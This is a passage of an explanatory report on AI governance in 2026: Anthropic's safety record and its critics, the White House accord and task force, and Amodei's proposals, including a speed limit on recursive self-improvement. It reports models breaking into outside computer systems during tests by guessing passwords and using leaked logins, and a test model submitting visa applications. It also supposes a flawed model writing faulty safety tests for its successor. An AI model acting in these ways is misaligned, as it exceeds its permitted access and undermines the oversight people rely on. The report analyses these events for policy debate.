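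Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued in unusual detail about Anthropic's record, an exchange thezvi describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money. It had delayed Mythos, blocked many questions about biology, refused to sell to companies based in China, quarrelled with the Pentagon and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He conceded that someone could suggest a hidden motive for each. Thezvi agreed that the decisions were costly, but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

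Calvin's list supported the opposite view. Anthropic had agreed to buy $500 billion of computing power, started a team to design its own chips and spent heavily on using AI to speed up its research. It had also weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it first published in 2023. The original policy committed the company not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if this meant stopping while its competitors carried on, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

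There is a reasonable case for the change, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But Anthropic could have foreseen that in 2023. Keeping the promise was easy while the dangerous models were years away, and the company withdrew it as they came closer. Customers and employees who chose Anthropic because of the promise had relied on weak evidence of its commitment. In a news report that the AI Now Institute republished as *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought the policy had never done enough about the everyday errors and misuse of chatbots. Anthropic still cited the policy when defending itself against Coxon in September.

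### Does fear sell?

Nobody seems to have measured whether an extinction warning makes people more likely to buy an AI product. Polls show only that people can fear AI and still use it. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

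Pew Research Center polls show a similar combination of concern and use over several years. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Serazio links to Pew's June 2026 survey when he calls AI "deeply unpopular". Yet the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. These figures suggest that fear doesn't stop many people from trying a useful product. They don't suggest that fear attracts users, because free access and pressure at work could explain the growth just as well.

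Serazio's own research gives a reason to doubt that fear attracts consumers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. They showed AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. Companies apparently prefer to make AI look friendly in the advertising they pay for.

Studies of warning labels have produced mixed results. Noel Brewer and colleagues gave 2,149 American smokers cigarette packs with either written warnings or pictures of the damage smoking does. Over four weeks, 40% of those with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of the others. But Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found in 1996 that warning labels made people more interested in violent films. Warnings may attract people when the danger is exciting, unlike lung disease.

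A third experiment may be closer to the case of AI. Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope showed smokers a cigarette advertisement with or without a health warning. The warning reduced purchases when the cigarettes would arrive the next day, but increased them when delivery was three months away. The researchers thought that when a product feels distant, people take a warning as a sign that the message is trustworthy. Extinction also feels distant to most customers, so a company that warns about it might gain a reputation for honesty. But cigarettes are familiar and the law requires their warnings, so the effect may not apply to AI.

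Such an effect would help a company sell itself as more careful than its rivals, rather than sell AI as powerful. Fear could persuade a bank that had already decided to buy an AI system to choose Anthropic over OpenAI, even if it attracted nobody to AI. Rolfes's argument about investors works in the same way, and it fits the polls better than the idea that customers enjoy being frightened.

### Who pays for the messages

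After Coxon resigned, each side accused the other of running a paid campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became more common immediately after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts belonged to industry-funded political groups, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the hosts of the All-In podcast.

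This is good evidence that people with money or power at stake helped spread the attacks, but it doesn't show that anybody coordinated them. Opponents would have reacted to a viral resignation in the same week without any plan. Johnston chose the accounts because they promoted these arguments, so his sample can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. He also found active critics with no known ties, including some on the left who dismissed the warnings as hype. Johnston leads an AI watchdog, the Midas Project, and has taken a side in the dispute.

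Wilcox (2026) made the opposite accusation in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column for the conservative site The Blaze. He pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The center offers grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed reporters at the Guardian and elsewhere. Wilcox also wrote that a communications firm, DEY, had sought interviews for Coxon, whose warning had looked spontaneous.

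Professional help doesn't make a warning insincere. Coxon still gave up his shares, and a man with 100 million readers might well want someone to deal with the press. The grants raise a more serious concern, because reporters may avoid offending the people who pay for their work even if nobody asks them to. Showing an effect would require comparing their articles with those of similar reporters who had no grant, which Wilcox didn't do.

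Safety advocates have a different complaint about the same money. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement, wrote in *AISN #86* that Anthropic's leaders had built most of the AI safety field and were "roughly its sole funder". It thought this discouraged researchers from criticising the company, for fear of losing grants or jobs. "Sole funder" is probably an exaggeration, since Moskovitz's philanthropy, which Anthropic doesn't run, also pays for much of this work. But the problem is likely to grow, because Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which the IPO made far easier to sell. Money from people close to Anthropic could make journalists more worried about AI, as Wilcox described, and also make safety groups less willing to criticise Anthropic.

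### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a signed text of three sentences, says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

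At least 80 people had signed by the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 signed later. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the heads of several groups that want to pause AI. Thomas Metzinger signed too, seven years after he accused companies of "ethics washing" in Brussels. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026).

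Many of the signatories agree with Anthropic that the danger is real, whereas Sacks said that the company spread false fears to win favourable rules. These signatories complain that Anthropic makes the danger worse while its reputation for caution brings in money and staff. In a debate that Albergotti described, the YouTube host Liron Shapira had already argued that the sincerity of Anthropic's employees made its mission hypocritical, because a company that worries about safety and still builds AI makes it seem acceptable for everyone else to do so.

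The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) lists three charges, and documents support the first quite well. Mint reported that Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and called this a "virtuous cycle" that could give it a competitive advantage. Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Max Tegmark, a signatory, said that Anthropic's leaders warned about self-improving AI in public but boasted about it "in private", although the boast was in a public filing.

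That filing also weakens the simplest version of the marketing charge. Anthropic could tell investors directly that its AI was powerful and improving itself, so it didn't need to hint at this by predicting extinction. The warnings in its prospectus don't show whether the company believes them, because American law requires companies to describe the serious risks of buying their shares.

The second charge, that Anthropic weakened its safety policy, is true. But the signatories' claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the new version and news organisations reported the change at once.

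The evidence for the third charge, self-serving lobbying, is more mixed. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened California's SB 1047, but later endorsed SB 53. In September 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. The bill would have overridden parts of state AI law and let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request.

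Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a response that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company accepted overriding state laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and promised to revise the text. Thezvi thought the proposed standard was far too weak to justify the trade. If he is right, the bill would have served Anthropic's interests by making it harder for officials to stop its models. This differs from the strategy Sacks described, because the bill would also have protected Anthropic's competitors from officials.

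Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends partly on whether it is judged against other developers or against the risks. In July the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, gave the company a C+, the highest grade of the nine developers it assessed, The Straits Times reported. The institute also judged that all nine, including Anthropic, were failing to deal with threats to human survival.

The signatories also timed their message for effect, publishing it when investors and journalists were paying the most attention to Anthropic. They agreed on little beyond the accusation. The pause campaigners among them want Anthropic to stop building advanced AI, while Verdon wants the whole industry to go faster. The signatories ask readers to reject the company's attempt to gain power, but they don't propose a law or a committee that could restrain the company.

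## September to December 2026: the White House task force, the new Congress and proposals for a speed limit

The campaigners who attacked Anthropic in November 2026 proposed no law or committee to restrain it, but other people had been working on such measures since the summer. The White House set up a task force, two members of Congress proposed a ban, and Amodei asked for a legal limit on how fast AI systems could help to build their successors. Neither the ban nor the limit was in place by early December.

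### From the employees' petition to Trump's refusal

"Pacing the Frontier", the petition that more than 1,200 AI company employees signed in July, asked the US government to create tools for slowing AI development. People could sign it without believing that it was already time to slow down. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that it was. He said that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that companies had to let safety work catch up, though progress would "still seem fast".

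Amodei had himself warned against "doomerism" eight months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He used the word for the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, for thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

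His critics could say that he had now joined them, but there was more evidence by September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's computers during testing. Six days after the essay, Google made a similar disclosure about Gemini, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These incidents showed that several developers had failed to keep their models inside a test, but they didn't show that AI could cause extinction.

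Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI* that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella endorsed the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators. Trump rejected the whole idea, and Axios reported that by 14 September he was saying the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

### An accord without penalties

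Two weeks later Trump signed an agreement with AI companies after all. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Nvidia signed it although Huang, its chief executive, had opposed Amodei's plan, which suggests that the accord is much less demanding than the plan.

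American accounting law relies on the same three parts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers to assess their company's internal controls and independent directors to hire the outside auditor. It also created a separate board to inspect auditors. Chief executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, whereas the accord has none of the act's penalties.

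An accountant can also compare a company's books with published standards. AI has no equivalent that everyone accepts, so an auditor might only be able to check whether a company had followed its own safety policy. A company could then pass by writing an easy policy or weakening a strict one, as Anthropic did in February.

The accord may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deception if it misleads customers by breaking a public promise, as the agency often has over privacy policies. But such a lawsuit comes after the promise is broken and would be hard to bring if the promise was vague.

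Amodei welcomed the accord but did not think it was enough. He argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is a good argument about extreme risks, since one escaped model could do great harm however carefully the other five companies behaved. For ordinary risks, such as badly tested hiring software, compliance by five of the six companies would be a large improvement.

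### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It is a governance committee, a kind of body his administration had opposed for nearly two years. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI.

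*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) names the task force's four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chairman, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, is a vice chair. The other two are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, whom he put in charge of the federal government's personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. A co-founder of the firm wrote the best-known attack on AI licensing, and the firm's money helped finance the campaign against state AI laws.

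The leaders divided up the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

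The choice of advisers matters because the Force has to rely on other people's technical judgement. Trump's January 2025 order re-establishing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology named his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks, as co-chairs. They became two of the government's strongest critics of AI regulation. If the council acknowledged serious risks, Republicans would find it hard to dismiss its report as the work of "doomers". If it played the risks down, supporters of regulation would have reason to doubt its impartiality.

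The reporting system addresses a real problem, since companies can be slow to disclose incidents. The break-ins Google disclosed in September had happened in May, when Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the other two it found login details in a public repository. Google disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to KTVU. Anthropic found its own three break-ins by going back through 141,000 test runs, so a company may also report an incident late because it hasn't noticed it.

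The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders responded by warning every AI company that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. A presidential task force can't fine a company for failing to report incidents or create a legal duty to report them.

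A developer would still be unwise to ignore the Force, because the departments behind it can investigate companies, buy or refuse their products and, if the Commerce Department is right about its powers, restrict a model by letter. A company may therefore have to guess which requests it can safely refuse. This uncertainty was what AI companies disliked about the Fable suspension, and the charter gives them no statutory right to a decision by a fixed date or to an appeal.

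Clayton called the first meeting "very good" on CNBC and presented the work as a continuation of the accord. The best argument for his approach is that it is fast. The Force met 11 days after Trump announced it, whereas Congress had been discussing an AI licensing agency since May 2023 without creating one. A task force can also change its advice without waiting for Congress to amend a law.

The meeting did little to advance the plan for a regulator like FINRA. A body that could compel developers to submit models for testing would need a firm legal basis, and new rules were not on the agenda. Clayton knows FINRA well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it, from 2017 to 2020. Under the Treasury's version of the plan, the new regulator would also have reported to the commission. Clayton's experience makes him a plausible sponsor, but he did not publicly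 revive the plan at that first meeting.

### The government's testers

If the Force or Congress required tests, much of the work would probably fall to CAISSI, the new name for the testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei named the centre as an agency that could set safety thresholds and block models that failed to meet them.

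That would greatly expand the centre's role. It began as an office that tested models with their developers' consent, and Congress gave it up to $10 million in its first budget, for 2024. Britain had started its own effort a year earlier with £100 million. Neither body can stop a release, but the British one, now called the AI Security Institute, had the budget to hire specialists and test models on a scale the Americans couldn't match.

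The British institute also shows that testers can be useful without legal powers, because developers want to know what a skilled attacker could do with their models. Under Amodei's plan, a company may be less open about its worries with an agency that can shut down its training run than with a friendly tester, so the government would need the right to demand information as well as the right to block.

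The centre may also lack independence, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the letter about Fable in June. If the same political appointees control both bodies, moving the decision to CAISSI would involve technical staff but would not by itself protect a company from a hostile president.

### The new Congress and the states

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027, about six weeks before the task force's deadline. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* considers an AI law more likely under the new majority but notes that Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a safety law would need either his consent or many Republican votes. Some Republicans might support one, since Steve Bannon and his allies asked for mandatory testing in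 May.

Most Americans favoured AI rules well before the incidents of 2026. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. People who agree with a general statement like this may still oppose a particular law, or care much more about prices and wages when they vote, so the midterm result isn't a judgement on AI policy.

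Democrats and their allies disagreed on what to do with their majority. In September Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. When Amodei published his second essay, Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

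The states had gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 was already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on the largest models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. California legislators had also been working on oversight of AI auditors since early 2025. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required them to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, was more generous to developers. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for inspection, but also to choose a lenient certifier, whose approval would protect them in court even if the inspection was poor.

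Amodei opposed that kind of bargain. He wrote that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from liability, and that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states go further in most areas. thezvi quotes and supports these passages. In June Amodei had taken a slightly different position, saying that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and that any override should be "surgical".

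### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published the second essay on 30 November, four weeks after the election. He again rejected a full pause, but asked for much more government power than he had in his September essay. He called the new essay "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". The table follows his five principles, with details from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile but sets them out clearly.

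| Principle | What it would require | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Regulators or independent evaluators, who would also see sensitive material that the public would not |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests for biological, cyber and other national security risks and for loss of control, plus attempts to steal the model | Government agencies or private testers they license; the government could block release, training or internal use |
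| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like that of employees, on the model of bank supervision | Government staff, or private organisations that governments license |
| A speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model can help to improve future models | A government agency, which could lengthen the wait substantially |
| Pacing the frontier | Safety and security requirements that rise with a model's abilities | A qualified agency such as CAISSI, which could block models that were too capable for their safeguards |

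The main change since Hassabis's July plan is greater attention to what happens inside a company before a model is ready for release. Amodei's plan would require companies to assess the risks before training a model and would allow the government to intervene before any customer saw it.

The fifth principle also corrects a weakness in the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that the draft would have let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophe. Under the essay's proposal, an agency could stop a model because its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities, even if nobody could identify an imminent disaster.

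This difference determines whether officials or developers carry the burden of proof. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulators can't judge models one at a time because nobody knows how to measure a future model's dangers reliably. They fear that companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strong if officials must prove that a model is dangerous, because unreliable tests will let dangerous models through. But the same uncertainty would hold models back if developers had to prove that their safeguards were good enough. Amodei's outline leans towards putting the burden on developers but leaves the standard of proof to whoever writes the law.

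Thezvi thought a company such as xAI or Meta could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework for California and another for its own use. He also said AI companies were giving embedded evaluators less than the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic had let in six researchers from METR since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. If full access is awkward even for a willing company, it would take a legal order to get it from an unwilling one.

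### How the speed limit would work

The fourth and newest principle concerns recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Parekh describes three stages. At first people design the experiments and write the code with some help from AI, then AI does most of the work under human supervision, and finally AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no person involved. He puts the industry in the second stage. Amodei calls the last stage "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and thinks it may become possible soon.

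He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control. People could use the wait to study the new model before it worked on the next one. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on, for example by writing faulty safety tests for its successor.

A calculation shows when such a rule would have an effect. Suppose a company needs a certain number of days to build each generation of models and can't start the next until the wait is over.

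| Days to build one generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

When a model takes six months to build, a 90-day wait per model reduces the number of generations by a third. If AI cut the building time to ten days, the same wait would reduce the number by 90%. The rule would therefore slow a runaway process far more than it slowed ordinary progress. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

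Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". On these figures, he is right about the speed limit by itself. A company that cut the time per generation from six months to ten days would still produce 3.7 generations a year under a 90-day wait, nearly twice the original 2.0. To prevent that, an agency would have to lengthen the wait or use its power under the fifth principle to block models.

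Anthropic's own version is much weaker. The company said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the inadequacy of this offer nearly left him speechless. He assumed for the sake of argument that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, compared with about a year and a half for six 90-day waits. Amodei did call the 14 days a small first step and an experiment.

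The rule would also need careful definitions. It would apply only to a "significantly" better model, so a company could make several small improvements, each too small to count. Safety research would be exempt, but the same work can improve both safety and capability. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and better at programming. An evaluator inside the company could see how engineers were really using a new model, so the speed limit depends heavily on the third principle.

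### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced several other steps with the essay. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, or later if its safeguards weren't ready. It moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

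Some critics suspected that the company had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as a sacrifice. Outsiders can't rule that out. But moving senior staff off the teams that build models sets a company back, and hundreds of colleagues would know if it hadn't happened. The pause in releases looks less generous because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

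*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning. This gave people who call safety a sales pitch a new example. However, investors may also have bought because of rumours, spread over the same weekend, that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts doubted them. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell how much of the rise was due to the pause and how much to the rumours.

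Rivals had not slowed to match the six-week delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The delay is substantial if American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, which is also a reason to doubt that he would keep repeating it alone.

### Would the plan favour Anthropic?

Hot Air argues that the plan would put Anthropic's friends in charge of its competitors. Few people outside AI companies can evaluate a frontier model, and many of those who can belong to a movement that Anthropic's founders and investors have helped fund. The article also makes insinuations about people's private lives without evidence, but its point about money is serious. The Center for AI Safety, which wants stricter rules than Amodei does, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's influence over the field.

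A law could deal with much of this by barring evaluators who take money from any AI company or its major shareholders, assigning evaluators by lot, or using government employees, which Amodei's essay allows. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, so the government would have to pay to train more.

Hot Air also objects to the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, which defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Current frontier models use about 10^27, and California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26. By Epoch AI's estimate, even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have exceeded the draft's threshold. The draft would therefore have covered models far behind the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. The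 essay's principles don't depend on that number, and a final bill could use a higher one.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about making the officials who would control it trustworthy. He argues that large companies with many lawyers would help write the rules and then "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's summary. The Fable suspension shows that his fear of officials is reasonable, but it happened without any of the new powers Amodei wants. Amodei's plan would at least require a defined administrative process before the government could block a model.

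Bullock, criticising from the other side, agreed with many of the essay's proposals but wrote that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that the draft was the only federal bill it had backed. He predicted that the company would continue to oppose strong laws, and suggested that somebody try to prove him wrong by writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to support it in public. Amodei had said he would make such a law one of his top priorities, so both men's claims could be tested in the next Congress.

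### The cost in the race with China

The speed limit would bind only American companies. A wait before each new generation would slow model development itself, so the delays would add up, whereas a 30-day review before release would delay a developer only once. If the wait held up all work on the next model, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead.

Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months. Hot Air suggests it is smaller, citing Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open Chinese model released on 4 November that scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence about the most advanced abilities, but the result is a reason not to plan on a full year.

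His answer is to slow China down too. He wants to block shipments of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and restrict distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, InfoCom reports. So the safety rules depend on the export controls working. If the controls fail, the United States could end up with slower companies and no extra time. Even effective controls may make it harder to reach the safety agreement with China that Amodei proposed in September.

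### Who decides whether to build it?

All five principles concern how companies should build more powerful AI. The week before the essay was published, the newsletter Obsolete argued that a legitimate democratic process would begin by "deciding whether to build it in the first place". It described companies' public consultations as little more than market research. For example, Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles it uses to train Claude, but the company decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

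Amodei denies wanting to hand society over to machines and says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. In a CBS interview in September he favoured oversight by a group of democratic governments, because a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. But he said this would be "the work of years", and Obsolete points out that he expects extremely powerful AI as early as 2027. If he is right about both, the technology will arrive before those governments are ready to oversee it.

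He could reply that Congress is democratic and that he has asked it for a law. That answers part of the objection, since voters can punish representatives who pass a bad law. But a bill based on his principles would assume further development, so it wouldn't give anyone a vote on the question that Obsolete raises. The residents who reviewed gene splicing for Cambridge had the same difficulty, because their council had asked them only about safety.

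Obsolete doubts that any public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour. A survey of 2,000 American adults, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, offers some support for this. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. However, the institute campaigns on the issue, and respondents didn't have to weigh a ban against lost medical advances or a Chinese lead, whereas a real vote would follow months of argument about both.

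The British embryo bill of 1990 gave Parliament two alternative clauses to choose between. Congress could debate Amodei's principles and the Sanders-Casar ban in the same way, as rival versions of one bill.
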